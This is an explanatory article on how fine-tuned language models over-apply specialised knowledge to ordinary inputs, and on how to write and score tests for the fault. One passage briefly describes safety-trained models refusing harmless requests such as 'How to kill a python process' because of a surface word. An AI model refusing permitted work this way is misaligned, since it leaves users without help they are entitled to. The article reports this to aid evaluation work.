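# Over-application of specialised knowledge in fine-tuned language models: how to test for it and reduce it

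## What over-application is and how it differs from forgetting and hallucination

Developers often fine-tune a general language model by training it further on one field, such as medicine or finance. This extra training can lead to over-application, where the model uses the field's knowledge on an input for which that knowledge gives a wrong or unsuitable answer.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on clinical notes, and a member of staff types, "My grandfather kept his medals and his discharge papers from 1946. What will the papers tell me about him?" The medals suggest military service, so a good answer mentions rank, unit and dates of service. A model that describes a diagnosis, a list of medicines and a follow-up appointment has over-applied its training. Its answer may be accurate for the papers a patient takes home from hospital, but the question was about military discharge papers.

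The exchange is invented, but medicine has many words that could cause such a mistake. "Discharge" is ambiguous even within the field, where it can mean a patient's release or fluid that leaves a wound. *Knowledge-Based Biomedical Word Sense Disambiguation with Neural Concept Embeddings* (2016) uses this example to introduce the task of telling such meanings apart. *README* (2023), a collection of terms from patients' records, marks words whose medical meaning differs from the everyday one, such as "resident" (a doctor still in training) and "formed" (of stool, solid). Few researchers have tested directly how specialist models handle such words. Keng and Sun (2026) did so in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* and found that a medical model classed "elevated" and "tablet" as jargon, though they could not establish that the medical training was the cause. The effect may also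 extend beyond vocabulary. Researchers who trained a model on old bird names found that it answered questions on other subjects as if it were the nineteenth century.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model computes its predictions from a large set of numbers called weights. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, sets the weights using a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *original model* is the model before fine-tuning, and the *specialist model* is the model after fine-tuning on one field.

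In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs an input x with a target answer y, such as an exam question with its key. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce a loss, which Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, give in its standard form:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ)

The sum runs over the training examples, and p is the probability that the model assigns to the target answer, so the loss falls as the target answers become more probable. The formula has no term for inputs outside the training set, so a change in the model's answer to the question about the grandfather does not affect the loss. A change like this, on inputs that the developers did not mean to affect, is called spillover, and over-application is one form of it.

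Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of computing power and memory in a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less of both. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The original layer turns a vector x into W₀x, and the adapted layer turns it into W₀x + BAx. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, but at rank 8, B (4,096 × 8) and A (8 × 4,096) together hold only 65,536. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the method shrank the file required for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments in which LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once a dataset exceeded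 what the added matrices could hold.

A LoRA model can over-apply its specialised knowledge just as a fully fine-tuned one can. Its original weights stay fixed, but its answers can still change because the adapted layer adds BAx for every input, medical or not. However, removing the added matrices restores the original model exactly.

Organisations still have practical reasons to specialise a model. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) points out that a general model may need fine-tuning before it can answer medical exam questions correctly, because medicine has its own terminology and patterns of reasoning. According to *DP-SelFT* (2026), providers often do not let customers fine-tune their newest models, and sending medical records to an outside service may break privacy rules, so many organisations fine-tune an open model on their own machines. Small models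 suit those machines better, and *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can make them competitive within one field. Running a model locally can also cost less. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) estimates that a mid-sized hospital with 648,000 requests a day would pay $900,000 a year for GPT-4o, compared with a single payment of $150,000 for a server that can handle the load. A hospital with such a server will probably use it for clinical notes and also for letters and staff questions, where over-application would show.

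### The four possible outcomes

The right answer to a *specialist input* comes from the field's knowledge, while the right answer to an *ordinary input* comes from general knowledge, even if the input contains words from the field. Combining the two kinds of input with the two kinds of answer gives four cases, shown here for the word "resident".

| | Answer from the field's knowledge: "a doctor in training" | Answer from general knowledge: "someone who lives there" |
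|---|---|---|
| **Specialist input:** "The resident changed the dose overnight. Who is that?" | Correct | Under-application |
| **Ordinary input:** "A resident of our street complained about the noise. Who is that?" | Over-application | Correct |

Under-application is the failure to use the field's knowledge on a specialist input. General models are prone to it. The one Keng and Sun tested, for example, missed the clinical senses of "dressings" and "compression". Reducing under-application can increase over-application, and vice versa. A model can avoid under-applying the medical sense of "resident" by always reading the word as a doctor, or avoid over-applying it by never doing so, but either way it will make the other error on some inputs.

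Deciding whether an answer is "unsuitable" takes some judgement, and heavy use of field vocabulary is a poor guide. Porwal, S and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2 on the documentation of a software library and counted 2.36 field terms per answer, against 1.58 in the reference answers. But the model's answers were also longer, averaging 86.1 words against 47.6, so they contained fewer field terms per hundred words, about 2.7 against 3.3. Those answers may be padded, but the questions were specialist ones from the same documentation, so the comparison included no ordinary input on which the model could over-apply its specialised knowledge.

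### Two senses of "knowledge boundary"

In most of the literature, a model's knowledge boundary is the limit of what it knows. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) places a fact inside the boundary if the model answers correctly under at least one phrasing of the question. In its tests, a LLaMA2 model correctly answered 24% of the questions in one collection with one random phrasing per fact, 50% when any of the available paraphrases could count, and 70% after an automatic search for the best prompt. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes an outward boundary around the facts that a model gets right under every phrasing tested, a parametric boundary around those that some phrasing can bring out, and a universal boundary around everything that humans know.

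Over-application calls for a different sense of "boundary", the line between inputs where a model should use specialised knowledge and inputs where it should not. In the usual sense, the boundary separates facts the model knows from facts it doesn't. The hospital's model may be able to describe both navy papers and hospital papers, so that both lie inside its boundary in the usual sense, and still give the grandson the wrong description. The two senses overlap in what the survey calls prompt-sensitive knowledge, which a model produces only under some phrasings. If the original model described navy papers however the question was phrased, and the specialist model does so only when the question mentions the navy, then fine-tuning has made that knowledge prompt-sensitive.

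### Forgetting, hallucination and other neighbouring faults

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skills through new training. A medical model has forgotten navy discharge papers if it can no longer describe them, however the question is phrased. In over-application, the model can still produce the general answer but gives the one from its specialised field instead.

A single wrong answer is not enough to distinguish over-application from forgetting, and even a large fall in accuracy does not always mean that a model has lost knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of the new training, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to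 about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when they did this at the 150-step point, and to 96% when they did it at the end of the new training. The retraining half did not contain the answers to the test half, so the model must have retained the facts. Zheng and colleagues treat performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task, and call a loss of alignment alone spurious forgetting.

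Palit, Draye and colleagues (*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, 2026) found that recall of some old facts collapsed and then partly returned while training continued on new facts only. In their simplified mathematical model, the collapse came from a shift shared by all the stored facts, which favoured the part of the vocabulary containing the new answers. This comes close to over-application, because the language model still stores the old fact but gives an answer of the newly trained kind instead. But synthetic biographies are not a professional field, so both experiments are evidence about a related effect rather than over-application itself.

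Hallucination has no agreed definition, as *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the term for plausible falsehoods. A model that names the grandfather's ship, when no such ship existed, has hallucinated. An over-applied answer may contain nothing invented; the account of hospital papers was accurate but irrelevant. The categories still overlap. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate cases where the model lacks the right answer from cases where it has the answer but still responds incorrectly. A false answer caused by over-application can fall into the second group.

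An error rate alone doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model is over-applying what it learned, forgetting or hallucinating. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model entirely on facts it did not know, then tested it on facts that the original model had reliably answered. It got 95.6% of these right when they stopped training early, but 55.8% when they continued until it had memorised all the new examples. They scored answers by whether they exactly matched the right one, so we can't tell from the scores whether the wrong answers resembled the new training facts or were wrong in some other way.

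Over-specialisation to a format affects the shape of an answer. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) describes a model fine-tuned on a task whose only answers were "True" and "False". Asked to summarise a report of a motor race, the model replied "True". After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to quiz questions were one of those two words. The researchers also compared this training with training on shuffled labels, which can teach the format but not the task. The two changed the weights in almost the same direction at first, but had largely diverged by step 400. The model had learned the format first, so this fault can appear before a model has learned much about its field. A medical model that describes the navy papers correctly, but under the headings of a clinical note, has only this fault.

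Refusal of harmless requests resembles over-application more closely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A model with strong safety training may refuse it because of the word "kill". As in over-application, a surface feature triggers trained behaviour where it doesn't belong, but the model withholds an answer instead of giving one from its specialised field.

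A single reply can contain more than one of these errors. Suppose the hospital's model writes that the papers record the grandfather's treatment for malaria in Plymouth. It has mistaken the papers for medical ones, which is over-application, and invented the malaria, which is hallucination. If it writes only that the papers list his diagnosis and medicines, the cause could be over-application or forgetting. Asking the model what papers a sailor receives on leaving the navy helps to distinguish the two. A correct reply shows that the model still has the general knowledge, which points to over-application. A wrong reply is weaker evidence, because the model might answer correctly if the question were phrased differently, but repeated failure where the original model succeeds makes forgetting likely. Testers should also ask the original model the question about the grandfather. If it too describes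 hospital papers, the fault existed before fine-tuning.

### Why ordinary accuracy tests can miss the fault

Developers commonly test a specialist model on its field and on general ability. The field test consists of specialist inputs, so a medical model that reads everything as medical loses no marks on it. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) tests general ability with German versions of MMLU (exam questions), ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and HellaSwag (everyday situations to complete). These tests can reveal a broad loss of ability, but their makers did not design them to include words that have both a medical and an everyday meaning, and few of the questions are likely to trigger a mistaken medical reading.

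A rare fault barely changes a test score. For example, if 1% of 1,000 questions contain such a word and the specialist model newly fails half of them, accuracy falls by half a percentage point. That is less than the standard error, which is about 1.4 points at 70% accuracy on a test of that size. Multiple choice can hide the fault completely, because a model cannot pick a medical reading that is not among the options.

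Jin and colleagues observed a related problem in a card game. They trained models to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards, with jack, queen and king all worth 10, and tested them under a changed rule that made the three worth 11, 12 and 13. In their main example, accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in fine-tuning and then declined, while the training loss and the test loss under the familiar rule kept falling. A developer who tracked only those two losses would have missed the decline. Accuracy alone does not show, however, whether a model that failed had kept the old values or made an arithmetic mistake.

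## Setting the boundary and writing the test items

Developers who want to know whether a specialist model over-applies its training will have to write most of the test themselves, because there appears to be no published benchmark for this fault in fine-tuned models. The general exams that developers usually run before and after training, such as MMLU in *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), measure forgetting. Keng and Sun's two jargon benchmarks come closer, but they measure how well a model understands jargon. A model could do well on them and still apply its specialist knowledge where it doesn't belong, for example by reading a canteen menu as a treatment plan.

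Test designers first need to write down where the field's knowledge belongs, because without that boundary they can't tell which answers over-apply it. They can then borrow from studies of misleading prompts and of knowledge editing, which means changing single facts in a trained model.

### Writing down the boundary

For the hospital's model, a document of a page or two should be enough. It should describe the inputs the model will receive and state which kind of knowledge the model should use to answer each one. The model should apply clinical knowledge to clinical notes, referral letters and patients' questions about their own care, even when a patient uses plain words. Staff rotas, parking complaints and questions about a grandfather's navy papers don't need it. If a letter complaining about a rude receptionist also mentions a missed dose, only the part about the dose needs a clinical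 reading. The rule should therefore depend on what the user needs to know, not on which words appear.

Clinicians should not set the boundary between medical and everyday meanings alone. *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* (Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 215 adults without medical training at the Minnesota State Fair. Only 21% knew that "impressive" findings on an X-ray are generally bad news, and 2% understood "occult infection", which more people connected with a curse than with a hidden infection. The researchers suggest that clinicians may not recognise such words as jargon because the words do not look technical. A clinician writing test items could overlook them for the same reason, while a layperson may not know that the medical meaning exists. It makes sense for a clinician to supply the medical meaning and someone outside medicine to supply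 the everyday one. Whoever is responsible for the deployment then decides which meaning its users need.

Reviewers will still disagree about some inputs. If a member of staff types, "I've felt low since the reorganisation. What should I do?", one reviewer may want advice about depression and another advice about talking to a manager. Gotlieb and colleagues had two people code each free-text reply independently and brought in a third when they could not agree, and the same procedure works here. If the third reviewer cannot settle the matter, the test writers should first try to reword the input. Inputs that still divide the reviewers can go into a separate contested set, where testers read the replies but do not count them as errors. Several similar disputes usually mean that the boundary does not cover that kind of input. In this example, nobody had decided whether staff may ask the model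 about their own health, and the person in charge has to decide that before the reviewers label anything else.

The boundary must also allow useful transfer, where specialised knowledge improves an ordinary answer. If a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, a medical model might say six minutes and add that someone with a weak immune system should prefer a firm yolk. That reply answers the question and adds a warning that a few readers need. If the model replies that eggs must be firm because of salmonella, it has replaced a cooking answer with a medical one. Reviewers can tell the two apart by checking whether the reply still gives a correct general answer. If it does, they should count it as over-application only when the medical addition is false or misleading in the user's situation, or so long that the answer is hard to find.

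### Items at increasing distance from the field

A model may misread single words and behave normally otherwise, or it may carry its training into subjects that have nothing to do with the field. Items at several distances let testers tell these cases apart. For a medical model, they could look like this:

| Distance from medicine | Ordinary input | General answer | Over-applied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
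| A word with an everyday and a medical sense | "Our host was exhausted by Sunday. Who is that?" | The person we stayed with | An organism that carries a parasite |
| An everyday question in medical vocabulary | "Our team is haemorrhaging goals. How do we stop the bleeding?" | Tighten the defence | Press on the wound |
| An adjacent field | "How much paracetamol can I give my cat?" | None, because it is poisonous to cats | A dose calculated from body weight |
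| An unrelated subject | "How should I begin a short story?" | With a scene or a voice | With the patient's age and main complaint |

The top row needs medical terms that also have an everyday meaning, such as "host", "negative" and "impressive". *The TouCAN Codebook*, a scheme for classifying misunderstandings between doctors and patients, separates technical jargon, which has no everyday equivalent, from everyday words that carry a special meaning in medicine. "Febrile" is jargon, so it can appear in a specialist input but has no second meaning for a model to miss.

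In *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (2024), Sengupta, Yin and colleagues tested whether models distinguish a word's specialised sense from its other senses. They chose five words from each of several collections of questions, including "party" and "notice" from legal contracts and "server" and "Java" from technical support. They gathered ten passages for each sense and compared the vectors that a model uses to represent the word in each passage. If a model separates the senses, the vectors should be more alike within a sense than across senses. For "party", BERT had an average similarity of 0.69 within the legal sense, 0.67 within the festive sense and 0.34 between them. Falcon scored at least 0.97 in every comparison, which the researchers took as a sign that it did not distinguish the senses.

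Their test is a good source of words, but its design is a weak one to copy. It measured internal representations rather than answers, and a system can represent two senses differently but still use the wrong one in its reply. The researchers also took many of the everyday passages from a dictionary website, because the specialist collections rarely contained the everyday sense. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from the type of text, such as a contract or a dictionary example, rather than from the sense of the word.

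Evidence that a test item's distance from the new knowledge matters comes mostly from knowledge editing, where researchers also check that neighbouring facts stay the same after an edit. *UniEdit* (2025) grades its check questions by what they share with the edited fact. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a question about the tower's height shares the subject, one about the location of the Louvre shares the relation, and one about the boiling point of water shares neither. Questions that share something with the edit are more revealing. A test with only the boiling point question would miss an error reported in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), which found that edited models tend to give the new answer even to unrelated questions about the same subject, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is New York".

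General exams have a similar weakness. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) compared editing methods on MMLU and on purpose-built questions, which separated the methods more clearly. Changing a single fact is a much smaller intervention than fine-tuning on a whole field, so these results do not show how far a medical model's errors will spread, but they are a reason to put most of the test items close to the field.

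*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) includes instructions for writing such neighbouring questions. If the edit concerns a country's head of state, the writer should ask about the country's geography, currency or history, but not about other political posts, because the same batch of edits may have changed those too. The answer should also be common knowledge that the original model probably has. Likewise, an ordinary item for a medical model should not depend on a fact that the fine-tuning data deliberately changed, and the original model should be able to answer it.

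Unrelated subjects need a different approach because it is hard to predict what the over-applied answer will look like. Before seeing the results, few testers of a model trained on old bird names would have thought to ask it about anything but birds. Testers who considered the period the names came from could ask for the fastest way to send a message abroad and check whether the model suggests the telegraph. For most models, testers will have to describe the fault more loosely, for example as "any reply in the form of a case report", and read a sample of the replies themselves.

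### Matched pairs

A model that never uses medical knowledge would pass every item in the table above. Each ordinary input therefore needs a matching specialist input that is identical except for the cue that determines which knowledge applies. A model passes a pair only if it answers both inputs correctly.

| Field | Specialist input | Ordinary input | Specialised answer | General answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
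| Medicine | "The report on my **chest X-ray** calls the findings impressive. Is that good news, and why?" | "The report on my **history project** calls the findings impressive. Is that good news, and why?" | Probably not: something looks clearly abnormal | Yes: the reader admired the work |
| Law | "The **tenancy contract** mentions two parties. Who or what are they?" | "The **birthday invitation** mentions two parties. Who or what are they?" | The two sides bound by the agreement | Two celebrations |
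| Computing | "The server carrying our **email** is overloaded. What would help?" | "The server carrying our **soup** is overloaded. What would help?" | A second machine to share the traffic | A second waiter to take some of the plates |

The medical pair is based on the survey result for "impressive". The questions include "and why" because a yes-or-no answer wouldn't show how the model had read the word. A model that had only become more negative in general would answer "no" about the history project without using the medical sense, whereas a reply about an abnormality would leave little doubt that it had used that sense. Asking why also helps with the X-ray, where a model could guess "no" correctly.

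A natural first draft of the legal pair would end with "Who are they?", which suggests people or organisations and so favours the legal sense in both inputs. "Who or what" is clumsier but leaves either sense open. The question also avoids asking for a definition of "party", because that would draw attention to the ambiguity, and a model might answer correctly but still misread the word in the middle of a longer task.

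The first version of the computing pair had a more obvious flaw. Its everyday sentence, "The server in the restaurant is slow today", was ambiguous because a manager might well mean the computer that handles card payments. Saying that the server is carrying soup, instead of naming the place, makes it clear that the server is a person. It also reduces the difference between the two inputs to one word.

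Pairs like these suit words with two senses. Writers can also use them for adjacent fields, for example by replacing "my cat" with "my teenage son" in the paracetamol question. Questions on unrelated subjects usually have no natural counterpart, so testers have to compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's.

### Registering two answers for each item

The table gives both answers to every input, and the test writers should write both before running any model on the items. If a reviewer decides only afterwards what counts as an over-applied answer, almost any poor reply containing a medical word may seem to qualify.

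This design comes from FakeContext-Bench, a test of 3,500 short questions in seven subjects, described in *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Prompts normally contain a false rule, a few worked examples that follow it, and a question about the real world. In one, the user claims that the average net force on an object equals its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time taken. After three examples, the user asks for the actual force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The correct formula uses the change in velocity, so the right answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons. The user's rule gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons.

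Li and colleagues recorded both answers in advance and kept only items on which they differ. Their program labels a reply of 8 as "reality", a reply of 24 as "context" and everything else as "other". A reply of 12, for example, is "other" because the model has made a mistake but has not followed the false rule. Of the six leading models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 49.6% reality, 40.4% context and 10% other. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the false rule on 81.9% of the items. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because removing the worked examples from prompts for a family of smaller models raised the share of reality answers, among replies that matched either recorded answer, by about 30 percentage points on average.

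For a specialist model, the labels become "general", "specialised" and "other". Combining the first two with the kind of input gives the four outcomes described earlier for "resident". "Other" covers refusals, made-up answers and most signs of forgetting.

A reply may also contain both answers, and Li and colleagues have no label for this. Their program labels a reply by the model's final commitment, which it looks for first in a sentence with a word such as "therefore" and otherwise in the last three sentences. It agreed with human judgement on 90 of 100 replies that contained both answers. It matched all 43 replies that people labelled as context but only 47 of the 54 that they labelled as reality, so it somewhat overstates how often models follow the false rule. Labelling by final commitment also works poorly for the egg question, where a good reply may end on the medical point. Testers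 of specialist models would do better to add a "both" label and have people read those replies.

A second recent test shows why the items should require models to answer a question, not just give an opinion about which knowledge applies. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) contains 959 multiple-choice questions, which were given to models with a true statement about the wrong date, place or person. One question is about Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25, but the accompanying text gives the wage for 1 January 1998, $5.15. The options include both the wrong answer that this text supports and "Insufficient information". A control version of the text gives the wrong figure for the right date, so it is false but on topic.

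The researchers tested six fairly small open models, focusing on questions that each model answered correctly without any added text. The true but out-of-scope statement made the models switch to the wrong answer in 29.3% of these cases, compared with 75.4% for the false statement. OLMo-2 raised the 29.3% average considerably; the other five models switched in 20.6% of cases. Wang and colleagues then took 200 of the questions and asked the models, in separate requests, whether the out-of-scope statement applied. The models recognised that it did not in only 62.4% of cases, although the statement included the date, place or subject it was about. When a model had judged the statement correctly, it still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. A specialist model that can explain when medical knowledge is out of place may likewise still use it.

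Both benchmarks test how models respond to rules and text that researchers put in the prompt, not how they use knowledge acquired in training, so their percentages do not estimate how often fine-tuned models over-apply what they learned. A tester can delete misleading text from a prompt to see what the model would otherwise have answered. It is not possible to delete a year of clinical notes from a specialist model in this way, so the nearest substitute is to give the same item to the model before fine-tuning.

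### How items go wrong

The most damaging fault in a test item is a disputed right answer, and it is easy to introduce. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) offers a useful rubric, which counts a question as ambiguous when a key word has several senses, the surrounding text does not settle which one the user means, and the choice would change the answer. Yet it labels "What is the weather like in Java?" as ambiguous between the island and the programming language, though most readers would think that "weather" settles the meaning. Because people can disagree even about a question this short, every item needs at least two reviewers.

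The force question from FakeContext-Bench is open to a similar objection. It asks for the actual force just after the user has said that the new rule gives it, so an answer of 24 may reflect deference to the user rather than a mistake about physics. Writers of items for specialist models can avoid this problem by leaving the user's beliefs out of the input.

Questions that depend on a condition seem especially hard to write. Wang and colleagues drafted 100 questions in which the misleading text differed by a condition, such as giving the date a film was released on disc instead of as a download. Only 25 passed their checks, compared with 959 of the 1,000 drafts that depended on a time, place or named entity. Many over-application items resemble the conditional questions because the deciding cue is a situation rather than a date, so a test writer should expect to discard many drafts.

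If every specialist item mentions a hospital or an X-ray and no ordinary item does, a model can pass by detecting those words. The remedy is to include them in both kinds of item. An ordinary item could, for instance, ask whether it is good news that the X-ray department's quiz team gave an impressive performance. Li and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a model they had trained to resist false rules. They suspected that it might be reacting to words such as "private", so they described each rule as private in one version and official in another, while stating in both that the rule applied. The model's answer stayed the same in 96.8% of pairs.

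Length and repeated words can also reveal the correct answer. Wang and colleagues required that the misleading text share no more words with the question than the correct text did, and they balanced the positions of the right and wrong options. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) cites research showing that models can often answer popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. When Wang and colleagues rotated the options on their 200-question sample, only 62% of the questions that models had answered correctly without added text stayed correct in all three orders. Short free-text answers avoid both of these multiple-choice problems but take more work to score.

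The fine-tuning data should not contain a test item, or a close copy of it with the answer attached. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* warns that many benchmarks are already part of models' training sets, where a correct answer may reflect memory. But the fine-tuning data for a medical model should still contain "host" in the medical sense many times, since that exposure might cause the fault being tested. Developers who plan to train against over-application later should also keep all variants of a pair together, either in the training set or in the test set. FakeContext-Bench has five versions of each of its 700 rule conflicts, and Li and colleagues advise splitting the set by conflict for this reason.

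Finally, the model under test should not write its own items. *SemBench* (2026), an automatic test of word senses, shows why. In its default form, the model receives a dictionary definition, writes a sentence that uses the word in that sense, and then defines the word from its own sentence. The answer counts as correct if it is closer to the original definition than to a different sense of the same word. This method needs little more than a dictionary, but a model can make the test easier by writing sentences that make the sense very obvious. A second form of the test prevents this by taking the sentence from the dictionary. The risk is greater for a specialist model, because a model that tends to read "host" as an organism may rarely write the everyday sentences on which it would fail.

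Another model can draft and screen items, as long as people make the decisions. Wang and colleagues had two models from outside their test panel check all 1,100 drafts. GPT-6 Astra, which had helped to word some of the texts, flagged 118, and Claude Opus 5.5, which had not, flagged 239. The two sets had only 91 drafts in common. A human reviewer went through all 266 flagged drafts, found no confirmed problem in 155, and excluded 64. Two people then independently checked each of 150 finished questions and passed 149. The exception was a question about Jamie Elliott whose supporting text described a James Harry Elliott, and nothing in the item showed that they were the same man.

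## Scoring the test against the original model

Testers have to run the same test on the original model as on the specialist model. If the specialist model over-applies specialised knowledge on 20% of the ordinary items and the original does so on 18%, testers can attribute only the two-percentage-point difference to the fine-tuning.

Developers often leave this step out. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. Of the seven publications that introduced the medical models, three made no such comparison and none tested whether an improvement could be due to chance. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model did significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly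 worse in 56.7%. These results measure accuracy within medicine and don't directly measure over-application, but they show how wrong assumptions about the original model's performance can be.

### A fair comparison

Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately to measure its best performance. A test of over-application measures what users will get, so both models should receive the prompt the hospital plans to use.

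Each item probably needs more than one wording. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six general models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, both before and after the training that turns the models into assistants. Placing the question before the text instead of after it changed the measured effect of that training by 0.30 on average, while the effect itself averaged only 0.43 in the same units.

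Whether the model reasons before answering can also affect the result. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and looked for changes in their behaviour on other subjects. When one model reasoned before answering, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. We don't know whether reasoning can hide over-application in the same way, so if staff will be able to turn it off, testers should run the items both ways. Kaplan also compared two sets of answers from a single unchanged model, which is an easy way to measure how much difference chance alone produces.

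A difference between the original and specialist models could still come from either the medical content or further training itself. A control model helps separate these causes. It starts from the same original model and gets the same amount of training, but on general material in examples of similar length and layout. Laubrock used several such controls in a training experiment. Every version of the model was trained on the same 20,000 conversations, and some were also trained on about 2,000 judgements of who had written a text, with correct, stereotyped or random labels. One control paired the same texts with an unrelated yes-or-no question, to train the model on the format without the task.

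Each training run also depends on a random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports larger differences between seeds than between any of the datasets or training methods tested. It estimates that confirming a difference of 6.3 percentage points would take about 11 seeds per condition, and one of 3.2 points about 40. If over-application varies as much between seeds, three seeds may be enough to establish a large rise but not a small one. A hospital that only has to decide whether to use a particular trained model doesn't need extra seeds, but anyone claiming that the clinical notes caused the fault, or that a new training method reduced it, does.

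### Three rates

The labels that graders give to the replies yield three rates:

over-application rate = ordinary items with an over-applied answer ÷ all ordinary items

under-application rate = specialist items where the model failed to use the field's knowledge ÷ all specialist items

other-error rate = items with any other wrong answer or a refusal ÷ all items

Refusals and nonsense stay in the denominators, because otherwise a model could lower its over-application rate by refusing the difficult items. The third rate is more useful when calculated separately for ordinary and specialist items, since a rise on the ordinary ones may be a sign of forgetting. Replies labelled "both" count as correct or over-applied according to the written boundary. All three rates are calculated from finished answers, whereas the priming score measures how much more probable a newly learned word becomes where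 it doesn't belong.

Each rate needs an interval as well. The Wilson interval suits this purpose because it stays sensible when errors are rare. For an observed rate p on n items, its 95% limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A hospital has 200 ordinary and 200 specialist test items. Neither model makes any other errors, which keeps the arithmetic short.

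| | Original model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Over-applied, of 200 ordinary items | 6, or 3% (interval 1% to 6%) | 40, or 20% (15% to 26%) |
| Under-applied, of 200 specialist items | 70, or 35% (29% to 42%) | 14, or 7% (4% to 11%) |
| Correct, of all 400 items | 324, or 81% | 346, or 86.5% |

A developer who looked only at the bottom row would be pleased with the fine-tuning. But half the items are specialist ones only because the test writers worked in pairs. If a share s of real inputs is specialist, the expected error rates are

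original model: 0.03(1 − s) + 0.35s

specialist model: 0.20(1 − s) + 0.07s

The two error rates are equal when s = 0.17/0.45, or about 38%. The specialist model makes fewer errors overall only if more than that share of the hospital's inputs needs medical knowledge. If the share is 10%, because staff mostly use the model for letters and rotas, the specialist model gets 18.7% of inputs wrong and the original gets 6.2% wrong. The threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If one over-applied answer is as bad as two under-applied ones, the threshold rises to about 55%.

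The test items are probably harder than real inputs, so these percentages probably don't apply to daily use. The test writers chose words like "host" because they expected them to cause errors, and most letters contain nothing so ambiguous. Before relying on the 38%, the hospital should grade a random sample of its own inputs and recalculate.

If a control model over-applied on 5% of the ordinary items, two points of the 17-point rise in over-application would be due to further training of any kind, and the other 15 to the medical material.

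### Sensitivity and criterion

The specialist model in the example makes many more errors of one kind and many fewer of the other. It may have become worse at recognising which inputs are medical, or it may recognise them as well as before but need less evidence to give a medical answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, can distinguish between these explanations.

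The theory assumes that each input provides some amount of evidence that the field's knowledge applies, and that the model uses this knowledge when the evidence passes a threshold. Using it on a specialist input is a hit, and using it on an ordinary input is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of input, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas for a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F:

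d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(H) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion H of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.93) is about 1.48. If a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, z is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of hits or false alarms and 1 to each total.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 + 1.88 = 2.27 | 0.75 |
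| Specialist model | 0.93 | 0.20 | 1.48 + 0.84 = 2.32 | −0.32 |

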